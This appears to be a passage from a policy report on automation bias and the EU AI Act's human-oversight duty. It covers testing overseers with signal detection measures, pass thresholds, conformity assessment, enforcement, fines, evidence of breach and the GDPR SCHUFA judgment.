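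The experiments also give some reason to treat awareness as a separate goal. On the logic questions in Bo's experiment, participants gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice. Only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence after following wrong advice than after following correct advice. Their confidence at least partly reflected the risk that they had relied too much on the AI, which is closer to awareness than anything the two designs achieved on those questions.

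Explanations and confidence displays give overseers information about the system rather than about themselves, so they fit better under Article 14(4)(a) and (c), which concern understanding the system and interpreting its output. Point (b) more plausibly covers inserting errors and giving immediate feedback, because an official who accepts a planted error then learns that her own checking missed it.

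Deciding first can do the same if the provider uses the stored assessments. Each month, the family-aid software could show an official how often she had changed her assessment to match the system's proposal, and how many of the rechecked cases she had got right the first time. This would take a minute to read and would be about her own decisions rather than people in general.

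## How can over-reliance be tested, and what would a pass mean?

A provider can test for over-reliance by giving overseers cases with known answers, making some of the system's outputs wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept. A pass is hard to define, because overseers can catch more wrong outputs by rejecting more outputs overall, including correct ones.

### Designing the test

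Suppose the provider of the family-aid system wants to know whether its reminders and training work. It could recruit officials from several authorities and randomly assign them to three groups that decide the same applications:

- officials who see no proposals from the system
- officials who see the proposals but get no reminders or special training
- officials who see the proposals and get both

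If officials who see the system's proposals make more errors on applications the system assessed wrongly than officials who don't, the proposals are misleading people. If training and reminders narrow that gap, they are working.

The officials should resemble the people who will use the system, which can be hard to achieve. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people whom they describe as physicians in an experiment on AI that classifies heart sounds (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Eighteen were final-year medical students, and almost half of the 48 reported no professional experience. A hospital could not assume from the results that its cardiologists would perform similarly.

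The provider could reuse the closed applications from its accuracy test as test cases, since experienced officials have already supplied the answers. The wrong proposals should preferably be errors the system actually made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Some should be cases where the system failed to give a warning, so that the test also covers omission errors.

The officials also need a fair chance to find each error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and she interprets it correctly. If an application lacks the proof of unemployment that would show a proposal to be wrong, accepting that proposal is a sign of an incomplete file, not of automation bias.

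A smaller provider could have each official work with and without proposals, as long as half start with them and half without. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, cites a study with this design in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

The test's working conditions matter as much as its cases. If officials will handle 30 applications a day while answering the phone, they should do so in the test. Repeating the test some months later would show whether the effect lasts.

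### What overseers know and what they do

Awareness and behaviour need to be measured separately. A provider could ask officials what automation bias is, whether they think it affects them, and how many wrong proposals they believe they accepted. Comparing that estimate with the true number would show whether they recognise the bias in their own work. The questions should come after the test, since asking them beforehand would warn the officials.

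Blanchard and colleagues find that nearly every study in their review measures reliance in some form, but few measure scepticism itself. Researchers often use people's behaviour to infer whether they became more sceptical.

The heart-sound experiment shows why that inference is risky. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then gave them 40 recordings in four blocks. The AI was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Participants still classified 58% of the last block correctly, which meant rejecting the AI's output. But only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

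Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence in these first answers fell from block to block, although their accuracy did not. Deciding first did not make them more accurate in the last block, where they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the sound and the picture did not match, so it is unclear how much of this was a response to the AI's errors.

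A good score on rejecting wrong outputs does not prove that a person is aware of automation bias, and a good questionnaire score is even weaker evidence of how they behave. A provider that wants to show compliance with both Article 14(1) and Article 14(4)(b) needs evidence for each.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Whether overseers reject wrong outputs depends on how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and on how readily they reject any output. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here, the signal is an error in the system's output.

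Signal detection theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer rejects an output when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

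Both can be calculated from two shares. H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An overseer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d' of 0, so her checking adds nothing. Her c is positive if she tends to accept outputs and negative if she tends to reject them.

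The formulas assume that suspicion varies by the same amount for wrong and correct outputs. This may not be true, so a provider should also report H and F. The provider also needs to include both kinds of output in the test. The last block of the heart-sound experiment contained no correct outputs, so it cannot show whether participants had recognised the errors or had just become more willing to disagree.

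When H is 100% or F is 0%, z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so an overseer who rejects all 40 wrong outputs has an H of 40.5/41, or 98.8%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people recognise AI teammates.

### A warning that adds errors

Suppose an official decides 200 test applications for family aid, and an AI system proposes a decision for each. The proposal is wrong in 40 applications and correct in 160. She rejects 28 of the wrong proposals and 16 of the correct ones. She then reads a warning about automation bias and decides 200 similar applications, again with 40 wrong proposals. This time she rejects 34 of the wrong proposals and 40 of the correct ones.

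Before the warning, H is 70% and F is 10%, so d' is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. After it, H is 85% and F is 25%, so d' is about 1.71 and c is about −0.18. The warning made her more suspicious but no better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones. Because these are yes-or-no decisions, each correct proposal she rejects is an error, and her total errors rise from 28 to 46.

The table adds two comparisons. Officials without proposals are assumed to get 20% of applications wrong, whether or not the system would have been right. The last row applies the same rates to 1,000 applications with only 20 wrong proposals.

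| Errors | System alone | Official without proposals | With proposals, before the warning | With proposals, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 applications with wrong proposals | 40 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 160 applications with correct proposals | 0 | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| All 200 test applications | 40 | 40 | 28 | 46 |
| 1,000 applications, 20 with wrong proposals | 20 | 200 | 104 | 248 |

After the warning, the official lost all the benefit of the correct proposals, and she would now do slightly better without the system. The warning looks like a complete success only if we count just the wrong proposals. On those, she made four more errors before the warning than she would have made without the system, which is the measure of her automation bias. After the warning, she made two fewer than she would have made without the system.

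The remedy depends on the result. If c is high, the official is too willing to accept proposals, and a warning or a change in incentives might help. If d' is low, she can't recognise the errors, and she needs better information or practice with the system's typical mistakes. A general warning about automation bias would probably change c more than d', because it gives her a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show her how to find errors.

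Low sensitivity seems to be common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but also rejected correct advice 66% of the time. By the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d' of only about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. Under-reliance was the main problem in these disagreements. The figures leave out cases where a person and the AI initially made the same mistake, so they do not show that over-reliance is rare.

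Berger and colleagues also tried a workflow in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. A provider that compared the workflows only by how often people rejected wrong outputs would therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

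Studies define a hit differently, so anyone comparing published figures should check the definitions first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, counts rejecting an error as a hit, as in the example here. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c.

### When errors are rare

One in five proposals in the example is wrong, because a test needs enough errors to measure anything. A good system makes far fewer errors. If 20 proposals in 1,000 were wrong, the warning would prevent three wrong acceptances and cause 147 wrong rejections. It would then be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance did more than 49 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, compared with four times in the test.

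Before the warning, the official made 28 errors in the test, compared with 40 for the system alone. Behaving the same way, she makes 104 errors in the 1,000 applications, where accepting every proposal would lead to only 20. If every error is equally bad, her oversight was helpful in the test but is harmful in the 1,000 applications.

Signal detection theory also gives the criterion that would minimise her errors. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, it is:

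c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

With a d' of 1.81, the best criterion is about 0.77 when 20% of proposals are wrong and about 2.15 when 2% are. At 2.15 she would reject almost no proposals and make about 19 errors in 1,000 applications, one fewer than the system alone. When errors are this rare, improving her sensitivity would help much more than changing how suspicious she is. The best criterion also shifts if one kind of error does more harm than the other.

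All of this assumes that the official behaves the same way when errors are rare. She will probably check less, so a test with many errors may overstate how many she would catch in ordinary work.

Testing at the real error rate avoids this problem but takes much longer. To include 40 wrong proposals at a rate of 2%, the provider would need 2,000 applications. At 12 minutes each, that is 400 hours of work. With 20 officials, each would work 20 hours and see only two wrong proposals. A reasonable compromise is to compare designs in a short test with many errors, then check the chosen design in a longer test at a realistic error rate.

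### How certain is the result?

Even a test with 40 wrong outputs gives an imprecise result. The official rejected 70% of them before the warning (95% confidence interval about 55% to 82%) and 85% after it (71% to 93%). The observed gain is 15 percentage points, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 33.

The harm is easier to establish because there are more correct proposals. The share she wrongly rejected rose from 10% (interval 6–16%) to 25% (19–32%), which is very unlikely to be chance. The change in d' is less certain because the data are compatible with a fall of 0.8 or a rise of 0.6. So the test shows that she became more suspicious, but she may also have become somewhat better or worse at recognising errors.

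A provider would need about 120 wrong outputs before the warning and another 120 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85%. One official's results are also weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform. If 12 officials each judge ten wrong proposals, the 120 decisions carry less information than 120 independent ones, because some officials are more careful than others and some errors are easier to see.

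### Overseers who know they are being tested

If every group knows it is being tested, the extra care people take affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between groups. If officials reject 85% of wrong proposals with reminders and 70% without, both figures may be too high, but the reminders may still have helped. The extra care could also hide a benefit, because officials who already check everything have little need of a reminder.

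The deployer can partly check from the system's logs whether officials behave in the test as they do in ordinary work. If they spend 12 minutes on each application in the test but usually spend five, the test results probably do not apply to their ordinary work. The deployer could measure everyday behaviour more accurately by inserting invented applications into the normal queue, provided that officials know it does this but not which applications are invented.

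### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A test can count errors only if someone can say which outputs are wrong. The authority's rules usually determine this for family aid, but in hiring there are often no rules that do. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but they note that identifying unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

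Laux and Ruschemeier develop a hiring example from that paper. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview treats a selection as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system selects 30% of the female candidates and 40% of the male candidates. The ratio is 75%, so the result is unfair by the provider's own standard.

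The employer may still consider the selection fair. With ten women and ten men, the system would have invited three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the employer drew the seven names by lot, it would invite three women or fewer half the time. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would be very hard to explain by chance, but they would not show which applicants the system had treated unfairly.

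The law does not set a numerical test either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that overseers must follow EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold, and that this law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a court could therefore classify the same output differently. For AI used in legal proceedings, there may be no outside standard, because only another legal procedure can determine whether a judgment was correct.

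The choice of standard can change a test result considerably. Suppose the 200 outputs in the earlier example had been shortlists, and the overseer had accepted 20 that were counted as correct but fell below the 80% threshold. If the provider reclassified those 20 as wrong, H before the warning would fall from 70% to 47% and d' from 1.81 to about 1.12, although the overseer's decisions were the same.

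A provider could get around this by having several experienced recruiters assess the test applications independently and counting only those on which they agree. But this would leave out the difficult cases, where overseers may rely on the system most.

The provider could also measure the system's influence without deciding who is right. It could show the same application to two random groups of recruiters, with a recommendation to invite the applicant for the first group and to reject her for the second. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second invite her. The recommendation then changed the invitation rate by 50 percentage points. If there is a right answer, one recommendation was wrong, and at least 70% of the recruiters who saw it followed it. If both decisions are defensible, the test still shows how much the system determines what recruiters decide.

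### Choosing what counts as a pass

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible criteria for successful oversight: people with AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without it. Their participants never met both criteria in the same block. When the AI was 90% accurate, they were 81% accurate. When it was less accurate, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done unaided. A provider could therefore have called the same oversight a success or a failure by choosing the criterion afterwards.

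Gaube and colleagues add a less demanding possibility, in which people need to take over only when the system fails or reaches its limits. This might suit a machine that can stop safely, but not a benefits office where every proposal affects a family.

Article 9 requires thresholds to be defined in advance but does not specify their values. Suppose the family-aid provider decides that officials must reject at least 60% of wrong proposals and at most 20% of correct ones, and that the whole confidence interval for each rate must meet its limit. The official in the example would fail both before and after the warning. Before it, the interval for wrong proposals starts at 55%, below the 60% minimum, and after it, the interval for correct proposals reaches 32%, above the 20% maximum. If the provider had set only the first limit, the official would have passed after the warning despite making more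 errors than before it.

No experiment can show that 60% is the right figure. A working group on legal questions at a 2025 seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). The provider should therefore explain which harms it weighed and why, since the people who bear those harms are not its customers.

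### Checklists or experiments?

Experiments like these cost far more than checking documents. But Langer and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on compliance testing that a checklist could never be complete, because one can always add more detail, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest she should work without a break. Experiments can compare several designs directly, but reliable conclusions often require more than one study, and possibly a systematic combination of many.

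Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a detailed checklist for providers of recruitment software. Its questions are meant to help providers collect evidence and think critically about their design. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the checklist for later work, so there is no evidence yet that providers who use it build systems that people oversee better.

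An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, recommended making randomised trials of human oversight part of the conformity assessment. It said a system should not go into use in its tested form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The final Act requires testing but does not prescribe randomised trials. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. The draft standard on human oversight does have a separate heading for testing.

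The two methods work best when the checklist records the conditions of the experiment. Suppose officials passed the test with 30 applications a day, access to all supporting documents and a refresher course every three months. The instructions for use could list these conditions, and the deployer could check each one without running its own experiment. An authority that gives its officials 60 applications a day would then know that the provider's result does not cover them. The result would also no longer apply after a software update that changes the kinds of errors the system makes.

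## How could an authority or a court establish a breach?

Before most Annex III systems go on sale, nobody outside the provider has to see its test results. An authority that later suspects a breach can demand them, but it will struggle to prove that overseers were unaware of automation bias. It should be easier to prove that the provider never properly tested or documented its awareness measures.

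### Who checks the system before sale?

Every high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, a check before release that it meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these checks. The table summarises the current Article 43, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

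| System | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Applicant ranking, family aid and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess itself |
| Mammography software and other products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own sector's law, usually a notified body |

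Under Annex VI, a provider that assesses itself verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). Annex IV requires that documentation to include signed and dated test reports and an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The maker of the ranking software therefore has to write down how it dealt with automation bias, but nobody will challenge it at this stage if it decides that a paragraph in the manual is enough.

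The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works. Until then, the technical documentation matters mainly as later evidence of whether a provider complied. Under the amended Article 11, it must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years.

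### What would a harmonised standard change?

A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The maker of the ranking software could show that it had done what the standard requires, instead of defending its own interpretation of "enabled to remain aware". An authority would then have to show that the provider had not followed the standard, that the standard did not cover the point in dispute, or that the standard was inadequate. The presumption is not absolute, because Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible reasons for non-compliance.

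According to the European Parliament's timeline, no harmonised standard on human oversight was available as of October 2026, so providers could not yet rely on one.

The Commission could fill the gap by writing "common specifications", which give the same presumption. It may do so if the standards bodies miss their deadline, as they have, and it expects no suitable standard to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. A provider that does not follow a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

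### What can authorities do after sale?

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act can complain to such an authority. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

Providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. It will rarely need the code to assess compliance with the awareness duty, because it can see the screens, default settings and reminders by using the software.

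If the authority finds a breach, it must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A provider could add a warning in that time but would struggle to redesign an interface and test it on recruiters. It may therefore have to switch off the affected function or stop selling the software while it fixes the problem. If the provider does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. It can therefore act on dangerous over-reliance even if it cannot prove a breach of the awareness duty, although it could not then impose a fine for breaching that duty.

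Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating recruitment, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are insufficient, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test could show how often the software ranks women wrongly, but not whether recruiters notice those errors.

Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, has supervised some systems, including most of those built on a general-purpose AI model by the company or corporate group that developed the model. If a company built applicant-ranking software on its own language model, the AI Office would investigate it. The AI Office can question staff during inspections, order the company to preserve data and appoint outside experts. But an employer that only uses the software remains under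 national supervision, so the AI Office would need the national authority's help to find out how recruiters work with the software.

### How high are the fines?

Article 16(a) obliges providers to meet all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14(4)(b), and Article 99(4)(a) sets the fine for breaching Article 16. The current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks up to €60 million, and a small one with €5 million risks up to €150,000. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

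These amounts are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority considers the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and what measures it had taken. A provider whose honest test proved too optimistic should therefore be fined less than one that did no test. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which matters because most of the evidence comes from the provider.

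Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a public authority that counts as the provider of the family-aid system may face no fine in some countries.

### Why is a breach hard to prove?

Awareness is an internal state. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that courts already establish internal states, such as intent in criminal cases. But intent usually concerns one person and one act, whereas the awareness duty concerns many overseers over months or years. Asking overseers whether they were aware of automation bias has limited value. For example, an official who wrongly refused aid to a family has a reason to say that nobody warned her about it, because otherwise the mistake looks like her own.

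One bad decision is not enough either. In the earlier test example, an official made 12 errors where the proposals were wrong, compared with eight for officials without proposals, so the proposals explain at least four of her 12 errors. A family affected by one of the 12 could not show from these figures alone that the proposal was probably to blame. By the same calculation, the AI accounts for about half of the missed cancers in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, and the aid accounts for over 90% of the missed events in Skitka's flight simulation. The weight of a single error as evidence therefore depends on how often people make such errors without the system, which a court will rarely know.

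An authority has an easier task than the family because it only has to judge the product, not explain any particular decision. It could re-enact the work as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be prohibitively expensive and slow in most cases. The software may also have changed since the disputed decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standardised tests for automation bias could one day reduce the cost, but they warn that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

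Showing that overseers were biased would not automatically prove that the provider was at fault. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias could serve as evidence of a breach, but the bias could equally come from an employer who allows one minute per application. An authority could separate the two causes by comparing the provider's customers. The interface is a likely cause if recruiters stop opening applications at 20 companies with very different workloads, while workload is a likely cause if they do so only at the three busiest companies.

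### What evidence remains?

An authority or court can most easily start with the provider's documentation, which can show that the provider never considered automation bias, or considered it and did nothing. A missing assessment breaches Article 11 whether or not any recruiter over-relied on the software. But thorough documentation proves little about what happened in use, since a provider can describe a reminder in detail without knowing whether anyone reads it.

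The provider's own tests are better evidence. If they showed that officials accepted most wrong proposals and the provider released the system anyway, an authority would have a strong case, including for negligence or intent. The authority could also fine a provider that skipped testing to avoid creating such evidence, because Article 9 requires tests against thresholds set in advance. A passed test is less conclusive than a failed one, because the provider chose the participants, the cases and the threshold.

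#### Logs and time stamps

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs of poor attention. Suppose the log of the family-aid system shows that an official accepted a proposal 20 seconds after opening a file with 15 pages of bank statements, and never opened the statements. She can't have checked them on screen, but she may have read them on paper earlier. An official who kept the file open for 12 minutes may have been on the phone instead of reading. A record of which documents an official opened is therefore more useful than the time alone, and a pattern across hundreds of files is more useful than either.

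Records of what the overseer did may not exist. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, the provider may comply without recording whether the overseer opened a document. The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a family's appeal takes a year, the logs may have been deleted by then.

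#### Override rates

An override rate is the share of outputs that overseers reject or change. A low rate may be a sign of automation bias, but it can also mean that the system is accurate. The table gives four invented cases for 1,000 proposals.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | What officials do | Override rate | Wrong proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reject every wrong proposal and no correct ones | 1% | 0 |
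| 7% | Reject one in seven wrong proposals and no correct ones | 1% | 60 |
| 7% | Reject every wrong proposal and no correct ones | 7% | 0 |
| 7% | Reject 7% of all proposals at random | 7% | 65 |

The override rate is much more informative if the authority knows how often the system is wrong. If 70 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officials override only ten, they must have accepted at least 60 wrong ones. The authority could estimate the error rate by having independent officials decide a few hundred closed applications again without seeing the proposals. This estimate would not show how many of the errors the officials would have made without the system, or whether the interface caused them. The method also works badly in recruitment, where experienced people may disagree about the right answer.

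#### Expert testimony

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. This goes slightly too far, because an inspector can see without expert help that a provider ran no tests or that officials override far fewer proposals than are wrong. Experts are more important for explaining why officials override so few. They can testify that a preselected "accept" button, rare errors and a long queue tend to produce over-reliance, but not that these conditions caused a particular refusal.

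A provider can hire experts too, and both sides can find support in the research. In Skitka's experiment, for example, bias training reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them. Laux and Ruschemeier report that in cases involving scientific uncertainty, the EU's Court of Justice has considered experts' credentials, their field and whether they work for public or private institutions. Evidence about the provider's own interface and users should count for more than the general views of either side's experts.

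### Does compliance mean that a decision is not automated?

Even if a provider meets the awareness duty, its customer can still break data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This restriction still applies because, under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific provisions.

The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

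Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be the decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore counted as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

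The court wanted to close a gap. If the score only prepared the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally could not, because it lacked the information. The judgment does not ban credit scoring altogether, because Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, subject to safeguards.

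SCHUFA leaves two questions open. The first is how often a bank must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's description of what banks do, as a commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The second is whether the court's reasoning applies when one organisation both runs the system and makes the decision. SCHUFA involved two separate companies, but in the family-aid example one public authority does both, so information is less likely to be lost between organisations. Laux and Ruschemeier apply the reasoning to overseers in general, because the court considered the whole process of granting a loan and not just who was formally responsible. A court may well agree with them.

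A finding under one law does not determine the finding under the other. A loan officer who knows about automation bias can still follow every score. Another officer, whose software gives no warning about it, may examine each applicant's finances first and treat the score as one factor among several. The provider of that software may have breached the awareness duty even though no automated decision took place.

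The same statistic can also mean different things under the AI Act and the GDPR. Suppose a bank's AI system gives 100 applicants a low score and loan officers refuse 98 of them. If the scores are accurate, the refusal rate is weak evidence of over-reliance under the AI Act. Accuracy is no defence under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the question is how strongly the refusals depended on the score. The bank would have a better defence if it could show that its officers assessed the applicants independently, for example by recording their assessments before they saw the scores.
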